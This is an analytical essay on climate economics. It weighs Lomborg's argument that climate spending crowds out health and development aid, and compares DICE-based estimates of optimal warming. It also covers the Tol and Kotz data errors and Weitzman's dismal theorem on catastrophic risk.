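Lomborg wrote in City AM's *COP30 must move beyond doomsday narrative* that the world has spent over $14 trillion on climate. Very little of that was ever available for bednets. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), rich countries provided or attracted $136.7 billion of climate finance for developing countries in 2024. At that rate, they would need more than a century to reach $14 trillion. Governments, companies and households spend most of the rest in their own countries, on things like wind farms, power grids and electric cars. A finance minister could in principle scrap a solar panel subsidy and send the savings to malaria clinics, but an aid agency cannot make that decision.

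Only part of the $136.7 billion is aid. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* adds together government aid and loans, the rich countries' share of lending by development banks and climate funds, export credits, and private investment attracted by public money. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* criticizes the reliance on loans, which make up almost 70% of climate finance. It estimates the true value of the 2022 total at $28–35 billion, compared with the official figure of $115.9 billion.

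A development bank cannot simply turn a loan for a solar plant into a grant for bednets, because the plant's owner can repay the loan by selling electricity, while free bednets bring in no revenue. Development banks can lend only so much, however, so the solar loan may still displace a loan for a hospital. The poorest countries, where the case for health aid is strongest, also receive little of the money. The OECD reports that low-income countries got $9.6 billion of the 2024 total, or about 7%.

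### Has climate finance displaced other aid?

In 2009 governments set the goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance, which they first met in 2022, two years late. Aid specialists ask whether the money was "additional", meaning that it came on top of the aid donors would have given anyway. There is good evidence that much of the 2022 money was not. The Center for Global Development found that the finance individual donor countries gave directly, excluding support for Ukraine and the cost of hosting refugees at home, fell from $142 billion in 2021 to $135 billion in 2022. The share going to climate rose from 17% to 25%, so climate finance grew by roughly $10 billion while everything else shrank by about $17 billion. The centre compares the shift to refocusing one in 13 existing projects, by value, on climate within a year.

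Like critics of climate spending, Oxfam accuses donors of diverting aid from core development to meet their climate goals, though it wants much more climate finance.

However, a refocused project may not have changed much. Donors count part of a road or a school as climate finance if its design accounts for floods or saves energy, and they have become more eager to do so. Kenny cites a finding that the share of World Bank projects with some adaptation money rose from 7% in 2010 to 86% in 2021. Most of the rise came from projects in which climate made up less than a quarter of the total. The Bank even counted $25 million of an Ethiopian rural roads programme as mitigation, although the programme would raise emissions by increasing fuel use.

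Kenny compared what the Bank's loans were for in each financial year, rather than how they were labelled. If climate targets had pulled money away from health and schools, lending to those two should have fallen while lending to the sectors with most of the climate projects grew.

| Share of World Bank commitments | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 7.3% | 14.2% | 10.1% |
| Education | 8.5% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
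| Social protection | 10.9% | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| Farming, energy, transport and water together | 43.3% | 27.6% | 37.4% |

The combined share of lending for health, education and social protection rose slightly, from 26.7% in 2015 to 27.8% in 2024, while the combined share for the four climate-related sectors fell. Energy's share grew from 11.3% to 17.4%, but the share for water and sanitation fell by half. Climate targets are unlikely to explain that fall, because water projects count towards them. Kenny also read the appraisals of 50 projects and found none that passed the Bank's economic test only because of the value it placed on lower emissions, though that value may have been decisive for a few components of larger projects.

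Kenny calls this evidence "suggestive at best" and concludes that the targets had some effect but probably not a large one. The documents cannot show which projects staff never proposed. In a few cases the Bank also seems to have chosen a clean technology that was not the cheapest.

*It's Time for the World Bank to Scrap Its Climate Finance Targets*, from the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, is much harsher. It argues that the bank's staff worked to satisfy climate accounting rather than to reduce poverty, and that the shift "hollowed out" aid programmes. Its example is an effort to cut emissions by 30% in Guinea-Bissau, one of the world's poorest countries. Kenny's figures fit the complaint about accounting better than the claim that aid programmes were hollowed out.

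Borrowers might well have chosen differently, too. The Center for Global Development's *Do Clients Want the World Bank to Focus on Climate?* describes a World Bank survey in which climate ranked among the top ten priorities in only 7 of 43 countries, none of them among the poorest. Education, farming, governance and jobs came up far more often. Critics can fairly object to lenders setting the priorities themselves, whether or not total health funding fell.

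### What happened when donors cut aid?

Health aid did not benefit when climate spending lost favour in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that climate spending had not been the main thing holding it back. Aid from rich countries fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026). The United States accounted for 70% of that decline. The OECD expects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion, the lowest level since 2014.

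Climate was also losing priority during the same period. In 2026, the World Bank dropped its target of devoting 45% of its lending to climate. Thomas (2026), in *The significance of the World Bank's climate retreat*, regrets the decision as a reversal of priority. The World Bank and other development banks had made record climate commitments in 2025, but that money did not come out of the grants that donors were cutting. Development banks raise much of what they lend on the capital markets.

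The OECD expects health aid to be 29–46% lower in 2026 than in 2024, and aid for malaria control to be as much as 59.6% lower. It expects aid for energy, which includes climate projects, to fall by 22.6%. The OECD did not yet have the actual breakdown, so it mostly assumed that each donor would divide its smaller budget as it had in 2024. The figures are therefore not evidence that donors favoured energy over health. Projected aid for malaria falls so sharply because the countries making the deepest cuts used to provide so much of it.

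The OECD attributes the cuts to strained public finances, geopolitical tension, pressure to spend more on defence and a turn towards domestic priorities, and does not mention climate. Lomborg's opportunity-cost argument assumes that money withheld from climate would go to the next best cause on the list, but in these two years donors mostly kept the money they cut from aid.

Displacement could still get worse. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* describes a newer agreement under which rich countries are to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for climate by 2035. Private investment and development bank loans count towards the goal, but a government with a shrinking aid budget and a growing climate promise has an obvious reason to relabel existing aid as climate finance. In *Beyond the Trillions*, Ward (2026) examines estimates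 that meeting the climate and development goals together would take about $500 billion a year more in official finance, and dismisses them as unrealistic.

### The Gates memo

The best-known recent version of the argument came from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who supports strong climate policy. His foundation has paid for work on malaria and HIV, and in 2015 he started Breakthrough Energy, which backs clean technology. On 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, he published a 17-page memo, *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025). In it, he called climate change serious and wanted governments to keep backing the inventions needed to reach zero emissions. He also wanted to eliminate the "Green Premium", the extra cost of a clean product over a polluting one. But he opposed cutting money for health and development to pay for this.

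Pielke, in *Bill Gates Shakes Up the Climate Discussion*, lists Gates's three truths with approval: climate change will not end civilisation, temperature is not the best measure of progress, and health and prosperity are the best defence. Gates's complaint about priorities was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. In the memo, quoted by UnHerd (2025), he argued that a "doomsday outlook" was leading much of the climate community "to focus too much on near-term emissions goals" and diverting resources from more effective ways to improve life in a warming world. PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions* reports that he wanted leaders to ask whether the little money set aside for climate was going to the right things. That question is mainly about how to spend a climate budget, and someone can ask it without wanting a smaller one.

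Some climate scientists called the doomsday view a straw man because few researchers expect warming to end civilisation, which is a fair point about researchers. Many members of the public do hold the view, if the survey Lomborg cites is right. But Gates used it to explain what climate specialists do, and a poll of the public cannot establish whether he was right.

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, accused Gates of a "false dichotomy" between climate and poverty. Lomborg answered in the City AM article that money can't be spent twice, and that the development banks had put $137 billion into climate in 2024 that would not go to preventing disease and hunger. He is right within a single fixed budget. But the OECD counts only $71.3 billion of development bank climate finance for developing countries that year. Much of the gap is probably lending to richer countries, since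 these banks include the European Investment Bank. Some of the money also addresses both climate and poverty, as when a farm project helps people cope with drought.

The economist Gernot Wagner raises a different objection in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, arguing that giving up oil, coal and gas is itself the best route to prosperity because clean technologies will keep getting cheaper. Where that is true, there is no trade-off between climate spending and health or aid. It is less true of steel plants than of solar farms, and Gates's Green Premium measures how much more each clean technology still costs than its fossil-fuel alternative.

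### Did the focus on climate stall development?

Lomborg made a bolder claim in 2026 with Indermit Gill, a former chief economist of the World Bank. *The Rich World's Climate Distraction* (Gill and Lomborg, 2026) argues that development has slowed as rich countries and development banks turned to climate. It first appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 1 September, and the Italian magazine *Tempi* ran a version in October.

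According to Messéant's summary, Gill and Lomborg start from the fall in extreme poverty, from more than half of humanity in 1950 to 7.6% now. But the number of poor people stopped falling in 2016, the year the UN replaced its Millennium Development Goals with a set that gave climate a larger place. By 2025 the World Bank was devoting 48% of its lending to climate. Gill and Lomborg think growth would protect poor people better, and estimate that a 10% rise in income per person could cut the number highly exposed to climate risks by nearly 100 million.

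Poverty reduction did slow, but the timing is weak evidence for the cause. Much of the earlier fall in poverty took place in China, which had little extreme poverty left by 2016. The Covid-19 pandemic and several wars followed. Aid, meanwhile, rose by 32.7% between 2019 and 2023, as IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports, although the pandemic and Ukraine absorbed much of the increase.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. The 48% is the total labelled as climate finance, and the Bank's lending for health, education and social protection held steady while that total rose. Ward's study of debt relief gives reason to doubt that redirected aid would have restarted progress. Cancelling poor countries' debts freed about 2% of their national income a year, but the resulting rise in anti-poverty spending did not last. If growth matters most, as Gill and Lomborg argue, how aid budgets are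 divided can explain only part of a worldwide slowdown.

Their complaint that development banks refuse to finance fossil fuels is more plausible. The refusal could slow growth where gas is the cheapest source of power. Kenny found one Chinese project where gas would have cost less than the clean option. But the ban is not total, and the World Bank was still supporting gas-fired electricity in Bangladesh.

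Whether attention to climate crowds out attention to poverty is harder to test, because nobody measures attention. If people had a fixed amount of concern for distant problems, concern about poverty should have risen as climate became a lower priority. Instead, the OECD expected aid to fall again in 2026, the year in which the UN climate talks failed, as Wagner notes in *The Fossil-Fuel Endgame Doesn't Require a COP Consensus*. This evidence covers only two years, both dominated by defence and tight budgets, so it can't settle the question, but it fits better with the idea that both causes depend on the same willingness to spend money on people abroad.

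## How much warming does cost-benefit analysis call optimal?

Economists can also weigh climate policy's costs against its benefits, without asking what else the money could buy. The "optimal" warming is the level at which further emission cuts would cost more than the damage they prevent. Using Nordhaus's DICE model, Lomborg puts it at 3.75°C by 2100. Other economists' versions of the model give figures as low as 1.4°C. Nordhaus's own estimate fell from 3.5°C in the 2016 version to 2.6°C in the 2023 version.

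### How DICE finds an optimum

DICE treats the world as a single economy and follows it in five-year steps for several centuries. In each step, workers and capital produce output, which releases carbon dioxide, though less per dollar of output as technology improves. The gas builds up in the air and warms the planet. Warming destroys a share of output, and cutting emissions uses another. People consume part of what is left and save the rest, which adds to the capital for the next step.

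As in Cline's version of DICE, deeper cuts cost disproportionately more. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, used this formula for the year 2020:

share of output spent on cuts = 0.109 × (fraction of emissions cut)^2.6

Cutting emissions by a tenth would have cost about 0.03% of world output, cutting them by half 1.8%, and eliminating them 10.9%. Barrage and Nordhaus expect the cost of eliminating emissions to fall to 2.7% of output by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper and the economy uses less carbon.

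The computer then tries different paths for emission cuts and saving, and keeps the one with the highest total welfare. The discount rate has the same two parts as Cline's but is higher, at 4.5% a year in 2020, falling to 3.4% by 2100. On the best path, the cost of avoiding one more tonne of carbon dioxide roughly equals the social cost of carbon. The temperature on that path is the "optimal" one. It is not a safety limit, since people still suffer damage at that temperature, but the model calculates that avoiding more of the damage would cost more than it saved.

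### The damage function

Nordhaus assumes that losses rise with the square of warming:

share of output lost = coefficient × (warming in °C)²

Doubling the warming therefore quadruples the loss. *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2016) bases its forecasts on a version in which 3°C of warming costs 2.1% of world output, which implies a coefficient of about 0.0023 on the square of warming. The 2023 version has a higher coefficient.

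| Version of DICE | Coefficient | Loss at 3°C | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 0.0023 | 2.1% | about 8.4% |
| 2023 | 0.003467 | 3.1% | 12.5% |

The new coefficient is about one and a half times the old one on these figures, though Barrage and Nordhaus describe it as almost twice as large.

They built the 3.1% from three parts. Published studies of damage gave 1.6%, although most of them leave out extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species. A study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, added 1%. The last 0.5% is their own allowance for whatever is still missing, so nearly half of the total comes from a single study and a judgement.

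The shape of the curve is also an assumption, because nobody has observed a modern economy in a world 3°C warmer. According to CleanTechnica's *How climate economics got the risks wrong* (2026), a slightly steeper curve can raise the loss at 3°C from 3% to 10% or more.

A smooth damage curve has no thresholds either. In the manual for an earlier version of his model, Nordhaus wrote that leaving out tipping points was consistent with a 2008 survey of them led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton. Lenton later co-wrote *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), which disputes that use of the survey.

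The formula is least believable at high temperatures. With the 2016 coefficient, it implies that the world would lose half its output only when warming approached 15°C. Barrage and Nordhaus put what they call a "warning label" on their own curve, which they fitted to evidence for warming of 1 to 4°C. The losses at 6°C in the table are extrapolations beyond that range, not forecasts.

### Lomborg's 3.75°C

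In *False Alarm* (2020), Lomborg started from the 2016 version of DICE, which Nordhaus had used to calculate an optimum of 3.5°C by 2100. Lomborg thought emission cuts would cost real governments about twice as much as they do in the model, because politicians choose inefficient measures and favour particular industries. When he doubled the costs and reran the model, the optimum rose to 3.75°C.

Bob Ward, who runs communications at a climate institute of the London School of Economics, attacked this calculation in a 2020 commentary for the school. Lomborg had taken the doubling mainly from a 2009 paper by Christoph Böhringer and colleagues on the European Union's climate target for 2020. In their three economic models, badly designed policy raised the cost of meeting the target by up to 67%, 98% and 127%. They warned that these were only "ballpark estimates". The EU met the target six years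 early, and its carbon price stayed well below the level they had expected. Lomborg also cited research on American states that require utilities to buy renewable power. Costs there were about double in most cases, but the extra cost shrank as emissions cuts got deeper.

Ward's objections show that Lomborg had no good basis for doubling costs everywhere, but Lomborg was right that DICE makes climate policy look cheaper than it is likely to be. The model's optimal run assumes that every country adopts the same carbon price from the start, which Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call highly optimistic. In any case, the doubling raised the optimum by only a quarter of a degree, and the rest of Lomborg's figure came from Nordhaus's inputs.

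Ward argued that those inputs were also out of date. Lomborg quoted a loss of 3.64% of world output for 4°C of warming. The IPCC had described the risks of that much warming as high to very high. It expected many extinctions, large threats to food supplies, and places where heat and humidity would prevent ordinary outdoor work for part of the year. These effects show how much harm the small 3.64% estimate has to include. The IPCC did not convert them into money, so they do not prove the estimate wrong.

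In *Welfare in the 21st century*, Lomborg (2020) presents climate damage as a small deduction from a large gain. He expects human welfare to reach 450% of today's level by 2100 without climate damage and 434% with it, a loss of about 3.6%. This forecast is a good answer to anyone who expects civilisation to collapse, but it is little help in deciding how far to cut emissions. A loss of 3.6% from a much larger economy is an enormous sum, and preventing it may be worth the cost even if everyone will be richer than today.

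Lomborg does not directly answer Ward's criticism of the optimum on his website. His *Response to Bob Ward* defends an earlier paper about national climate pledges. He did answer the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who reviewed *False Alarm* harshly in the New York Times. *A response to Joe Stiglitz*, also on the website, rejects 12 of the review's claims. In a letter to the newspaper, reprinted as *Bjorn Lomborg responds to Stiglitz on climate change* (2020), Lomborg appealed to Nordhaus as the only climate economist to have won a Nobel prize.

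Lomborg has kept the 3.75°C figure. According to a Hoover Institution summary of his 2024 essay on climate change, he recommends a moderate, slowly rising carbon tax that could hold warming to that level by the end of the century.

### Which inputs matter most?

In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Hänsel, Drupp, Johansson and several colleagues pointed out that the Nobel committee honoured Nordhaus for his method, not for the policies that DICE recommends at its standard settings. They kept the method, replaced the inputs of the 2016 version of DICE one after another, and recorded how far the optimal warming for 2100 moved.

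Hänsel and colleagues first corrected the climate part of Nordhaus's model. Nordhaus had simplified the carbon cycle in a way that suited very high emissions, so his model left too much carbon dioxide in the air when emissions were low. Its temperature response also did not match that of the leading climate models. Correcting both problems lowered optimal warming from 3.5°C to just under 3°C. They kept Nordhaus's climate sensitivity of 3.1°C, so this result does not depend on a more sensitive climate.

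The team revising DICE next changed its damage function. Nordhaus had fitted his curve to a collection of published estimates, some of which were not independent of one another. The economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner had corrected for this and estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 6.7%, compared with Nordhaus's 2.1%. Sterner was also a member of the team revising DICE. With his and Howard's estimate, the optimal warming fell to 2.2°C.

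For the discount rate, the team used a survey of 173 experts. If income grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's settings give a rate of 4.4%, while the median survey answers give 2.5%. The team ran the model separately with each expert's settings and took the middle result. It also ran the model once with the median answers, which gives lower temperatures.

The remaining changes concerned methane and other gases, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, and how fast the world can cut emissions.

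| Optimal warming by 2100 | Nordhaus's discounting | Middle result of 173 runs | Median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2016 version | 3.5°C | 3.1°C | 2.5°C |
| New climate and damage inputs | 2.2°C | 2.0°C | 1.7°C |
| Lower emissions of other gases as well | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.5°C |
| All changes | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.4°C |

Hänsel and colleagues concluded that discounting had the largest effect. In the original model, switching from Nordhaus's discounting settings to the median answers lowers the optimum by one degree. After the other inputs have changed, the same switch lowers it by 0.5 or 0.6 degrees. But if Nordhaus's discounting is kept, the damage function matters most, accounting for 0.7 of the 1.5 degrees between the original optimum and the final one.

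This is awkward for Lomborg, who defends a discount rate of 4 or 5%. Even if he rejects the experts' ethical views about future generations, the revised model can still give an optimal warming of 2°C, because its new climate and damage figures do not depend on those views.

The result also has weaknesses. The team took as given the lower emissions of methane and other gases from another model, so the calculation leaves out the cost of achieving them. They assumed the world could remove more carbon dioxide than it emits from 2050 onwards, although nobody knows whether this will be possible on a large scale. Like Nordhaus, they assumed efficient policy everywhere.

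Other researchers have reached similar temperatures with different methods. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, published in 2020, combines the 2013 version of DICE with damages estimated from the past effects of temperature on economic growth, and finds an optimum near 2°C. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, from 2021, tests three damage functions, the lowest of which is Nordhaus's 2016 curve.

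### Nordhaus's revised optimum

By 2024 Nordhaus had lowered his own figure. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the final form of the 2023 version of DICE, which has an optimum of 2.6°C by 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus had raised the damage estimate and adopted a carbon cycle from the same family as the one Hänsel and colleagues used. They also added the option of cutting methane and other gases at a cost, where earlier versions allowed cuts only to industrial carbon dioxide.

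Their optimum falls where it does because limiting warming further would save less and require a higher carbon price. Under current policies, they expect warming of 3.6°C in 2100 and an annual loss of 4.4% of output. Holding warming to 2.6°C reduces the loss to 2.3%, saving 2.1% of output a year. Going on to 2°C reduces the loss to 1.4%, saving only another 0.9%, and raises the carbon price needed in 2050 from $115 to $200 a tonne.

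| Policy | Loss of output in 2100 | Gain over current policies, present value |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 4.4% | none |
| Paris pledges, extended to 2100 | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| 2°C limit | 1.4% | $107 trillion |
| Optimal policy (2.6°C) | 2.3% | $120 trillion |

The exact optimum matters less than the debate over it might suggest. The 2°C limit fails a strict cost-benefit test because it costs more than the extra damage it prevents, but it still captures about 90% of the available gain. By this reckoning, a government that aimed for 2°C when 2.6°C was right would make a small mistake, much smaller than keeping to current policies.

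Lomborg's 3.75°C is higher than the 3.6°C that Barrage and Nordhaus expect with no new policy. The comparison is rough because Lomborg's figure came from an older version of the model, which projected more warming without new policy. Even so, anyone who used the newer version and aimed for 3.75°C would have no reason to strengthen climate policy, and would give up nearly all of the $120 trillion.

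Barrage and Nordhaus also found that the 2°C limit passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2%, or if damage at 3°C of warming is 9% of output, a figure they chose from the range that Howard and Sterner preferred. They have reservations about how Howard and Sterner chose and combined their estimates, but call the higher figure a reasonable, more pessimistic reading of the research. The social cost of carbon for 2020 is $50 a tonne on the optimal path, but rises to $176 with the 2% discount rate and $124 with the higher damage figure.

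The model does not support the stricter UN target of 1.5°C. Barrage and Nordhaus found that meeting it would require emissions to fall almost to zero within five years, which they considered infeasible. The critics can still cite Nordhaus against the 1.5°C target, although Hänsel and colleagues, who allowed for large-scale carbon removal, found it optimal for about a third of their experts.

Some critics still describe Nordhaus's work as though it had not changed. DOE (2025), the US Energy Department review that Koonin helped write, cites him as generally favouring modest policy and leaving most aggressive measures until later in the century. That was a fair description of earlier versions of his model, but in the current one the optimal policy cuts emissions by 39% by 2050 and 84% by 2100, compared with 10% and 22% under current policies.

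### Tol's survey and the claim of net benefits

Ridley goes further than Lomborg and says that warming will do more good than harm for decades. He made the case in *The Spectator* in October 2013, relying on a survey of damage estimates that Richard Tol had published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2009. In January 2018 Ridley told the House of Lords that climate economists and the IPCC agreed that the economic effects of warming would be positive for the next 40 or 50 years.

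Ward gives the history of Tol's survey in the Grantham Research Institute's *'Lukewarmer' wrong again about climate change impacts* (2018). After Ridley cited the survey, Ward checked it and found numerous errors. Tol published a correction in 2014. He blamed "gremlins" for removing the minus signs from two estimates, which had made losses appear as gains. After two partial corrections, the journal's editors published their own note. Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat examined the corrected version in 2017 and judged 10 of its 21 estimates inaccurate or impossible to replicate. Ward is a long-standing opponent of Tol and Ridley, but the journal's corrections and Nordhaus's check support him.

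Ridley was also wrong about the consensus. The IPCC's 2014 report found that two of three published estimates for warming of up to 2°C showed an overall loss. Nordhaus and Moffat counted losses in five of seven. Ridley could fairly have said that a minority of economists had found that mild warming might bring a small net gain.

Even a real net gain from warming would be a poor argument against cutting emissions, because policy can only affect future warming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1°C of warming raised world income by 1% and 2°C returned it to its starting level. The total effect would not be negative at any point up to 2°C, but all warming after the first degree would do harm, and the world has already warmed by more than 1°C. Carbon dioxide emitted now will also keep warming the planet long after Ridley's 40 or 50 years have ended.

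### The retracted Nature estimate

Researchers who warn of severe damage have made serious errors too. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They estimated that past emissions and the warming already on its way would leave world income 19% lower by 2049 than it would otherwise be. Under high emissions, they put the loss at about 62% by 2100.

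In August 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on faulty economic data from Uzbekistan. Excluding Uzbekistan lowered the estimated loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. Another critic argued that Kotz and colleagues had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are, and so had understated the uncertainty. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. The Kotz team's revised estimate for the middle of the century was about 17%, close to the original, but with a wider margin of error.

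This was at least as serious a failure as Tol's. Banks and governments had already used the estimate, and the paper had passed review at a leading journal. But the failure does not affect the case for an optimum of 2.6°C or lower, because Hänsel and colleagues and Barrage and Nordhaus published before the paper appeared and used other damage figures.

### Damage estimates in 2025 and 2026

Economists still have not agreed on a damage figure. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, published in 2025, contrasts the same two estimates that Nordhaus and his critics disagreed over in 2020, losses of 2.1% and 6.7% of output at 3°C. Barrage and Nordhaus's 3.1% is near the bottom of this range. Hänsel and colleagues noted that expert surveys and studies of how past temperatures affected incomes suggest losses of around 10% or more.

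Some damage estimates are far higher. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by about 12%. They compared world output with swings in the global average temperature, whereas most earlier researchers had used temperatures in individual countries. Their method can capture the effects of storms and heatwaves that accompany a warmer planet, but it uses short natural temperature swings to predict the effects of warming that lasts for centuries, during which people can adapt.

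Much of the disagreement is about whether warming makes an economy smaller once or slows its growth year after year. Nordhaus's damage function subtracts a share of each year's output but doesn't change productivity growth. If warming also slows that growth, small yearly losses accumulate. An economy that grows by 1.8% a year instead of 2% is about 18% smaller after a century. For the same reason, small errors in the data can have very large effects on such estimates, as Kotz and colleagues found.

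The estimates of loss differ enough to change the policy. With a loss of 3.1%, the optimum is 2.6°C, and with 9%, even the 2°C limit passes a cost-benefit test. Lomborg's figure would be hard to reproduce even with a loss of 2.1%. Hänsel and colleagues used that loss and Nordhaus's own discounting, and got an optimum of just under 3°C after correcting the climate part of the model.

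## Can cost-benefit analysis handle a small chance of catastrophe?

Cost-benefit analysis can include a small chance of catastrophe, but the result depends mostly on how bad the worst case is, which nobody can measure. The usual estimates of optimal warming largely avoid this difficulty because economists tend to run models such as DICE with one best estimate for each input, so the results reflect the likely course of warming. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that unlikely cases could matter more than all the likely ones together.

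### A 1% chance of ruin

Suppose a person has a 99% chance of losing 2% of their income and a 1% chance of losing 90%. The average loss is 2.9%. Most people would pay more than that to escape the gamble, because a lost dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Economists express this with a utility function, a formula that converts consumption into well-being. A common choice is

utility = −1 ÷ consumption

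With this formula, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved, and 100 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of it. If normal income is 1, the average utility of the gamble is

0.99 × (−1 ÷ 0.98) + 0.01 × (−1 ÷ 0.10) = −1.11

A guaranteed income of 0.901 gives the same utility. The person would therefore give up 9.9% of income to avoid the gamble, more than three times the average loss. The table varies only the size of the worst loss.

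| Worst loss (1% chance) | Average loss | Share of income worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 3.0% | 91% |

Across the last three rows, the average loss hardly changes, but the sum worth paying rises from a tenth of income to nine-tenths. No one knows whether the worst possible warming would destroy 90% or 99% of what people consume, since nothing like it has happened to a modern economy.

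The sums in the table are for complete protection, which no climate policy offers. A policy that cut the chance of a 90% loss from 1% to 0.5% would be worth about 4% of income.

### The dismal theorem

The example fixes both the worst loss and its probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what follows if neither is known. His answer, which he called the "dismal theorem", is that under certain assumptions there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption.

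Weitzman assumes that scientists do not know the spread of possible outcomes and must estimate it from a limited number of observations. If they knew the spread, they could describe the outcomes with a bell curve. Since they do not, they must average over many bell curves, some narrow and some very wide. The wide ones give extreme outcomes much more probability, so the averaged curve has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but the curve never becomes a bell curve, because disasters are too rare for anyone to observe many of them. The result holds only if nothing known beforehand rules out a very wide spread.

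A fat tail can make a large difference even when two probability curves match for ordinary outcomes. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two curves for climate sensitivity, each with a 50% chance of a value above 3°C and a 15% chance of one above 4.5°C.

| Climate sensitivity above | Fat tail | Thin tail (bell curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
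| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | less than one in a million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | about 3 in 10 billion |

Weitzman also assumes that people are risk-averse, so an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as they grow poorer. He measures losses on a logarithmic scale, on which each step down cuts consumption by the same proportion. If utility is −1 ÷ consumption, for example, a step that cuts consumption by 63% makes an extra unit 7.4 times as valuable. In a fat tail, the probability falls by a smaller and smaller proportion with each step. Far enough down, the value of an extra unit therefore grows faster than the probability falls, and each worse outcome adds more to the total than the one before.

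The last assumption is that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If consumption has any floor above zero, the total is finite. The theorem may also depend on losses too large to be meaningful. If the probability falls with the tenth power of the loss on the logarithmic scale, the worst outcomes begin to dominate once consumption drops below 0.7% of today's level. If far more data make the probability fall with the hundredth power, they dominate only below a billionth of a billionth of today's level, long after people would have died.

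Weitzman therefore set a lower limit on consumption, based on the "value of a statistical life". Economists estimate this value from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. He needed an equivalent figure for civilisation as a whole and admitted that nobody knew it. As an illustration, he assumed a value of 1,000 times yearly consumption per person and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe ending all life. People would then give up 83% of their consumption to prevent it. With a value of 100 times consumption, roughly what studies find for one human life, they would give up 33%.

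### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applied to the climate. He concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs conditions that many kinds of uncertainty do not meet, and he set out the reasons at length in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One reason is that treating a loss as unlimited leads to absurd advice. Nordhaus imagined that governments could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of impact is one in a number with a million zeros. No society behaves like that. He proposed treating the end of consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

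Nordhaus also argued that the physical uncertainty has a limit. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide warmed the planet, and warming in turn released more carbon dioxide, so the link between them in the ice overstates the effect of the gas alone. Nordhaus therefore used it to set an upper bound on climate sensitivity of about 12°C. This removes the infinity if damage at 12°C is also limited. The bound is not very reassuring, though. According to research on human heat tolerance that Weitzman cites, 11–12°C of warming would leave more than half of today's population living in places where, at least once a year, six hours of exposure would kill.

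Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to see how quickly economic disasters become rarer as they become more severe. Output per person fell by more than half over a decade in 1.1% of country-years, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. He found that larger falls became rarer quickly enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people were about twice as averse to risk as the formula −1 ÷ consumption assumes.

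This evidence is useful for national disasters but weak for global ones. A ruined country can trade with its neighbours, receive aid from them and send them refugees, but none of this is possible if the whole planet is ruined. The record also cannot include a global collapse, because no one would have survived to compile it. Finally, Nordhaus tested whether consumption itself has a fat tail, but in Weitzman's theorem it is the logarithm of consumption that has one, which makes near-total losses much more likely.

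Nordhaus's most practical objection is that the theorem does not show how much any policy would reduce the risk. An asteroid too large to deflect adds to humanity's expected loss but gives no one a reason to spend money on deflecting it. Climate spending likewise deserves credit only for the amount by which it reduces the chance or severity of disaster. Anyone who uses the small chance of catastrophe to justify a carbon tax must therefore estimate how much the tax would reduce that risk.

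The two men also disagreed about the probabilities. Weitzman had averaged the results of 22 studies and inferred a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeded 7°C. He then allowed for slow effects such as methane escaping from thawing ground, which raised his estimate to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that studies using different evidence should narrow the range when combined, so averaging their extremes exaggerates the uncertainty. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that most climate scientists regard the studies as competing models, not as repeated measurements from a single model. He added that he would still be alarmed if the chance of exceeding 10°C were only 2%.

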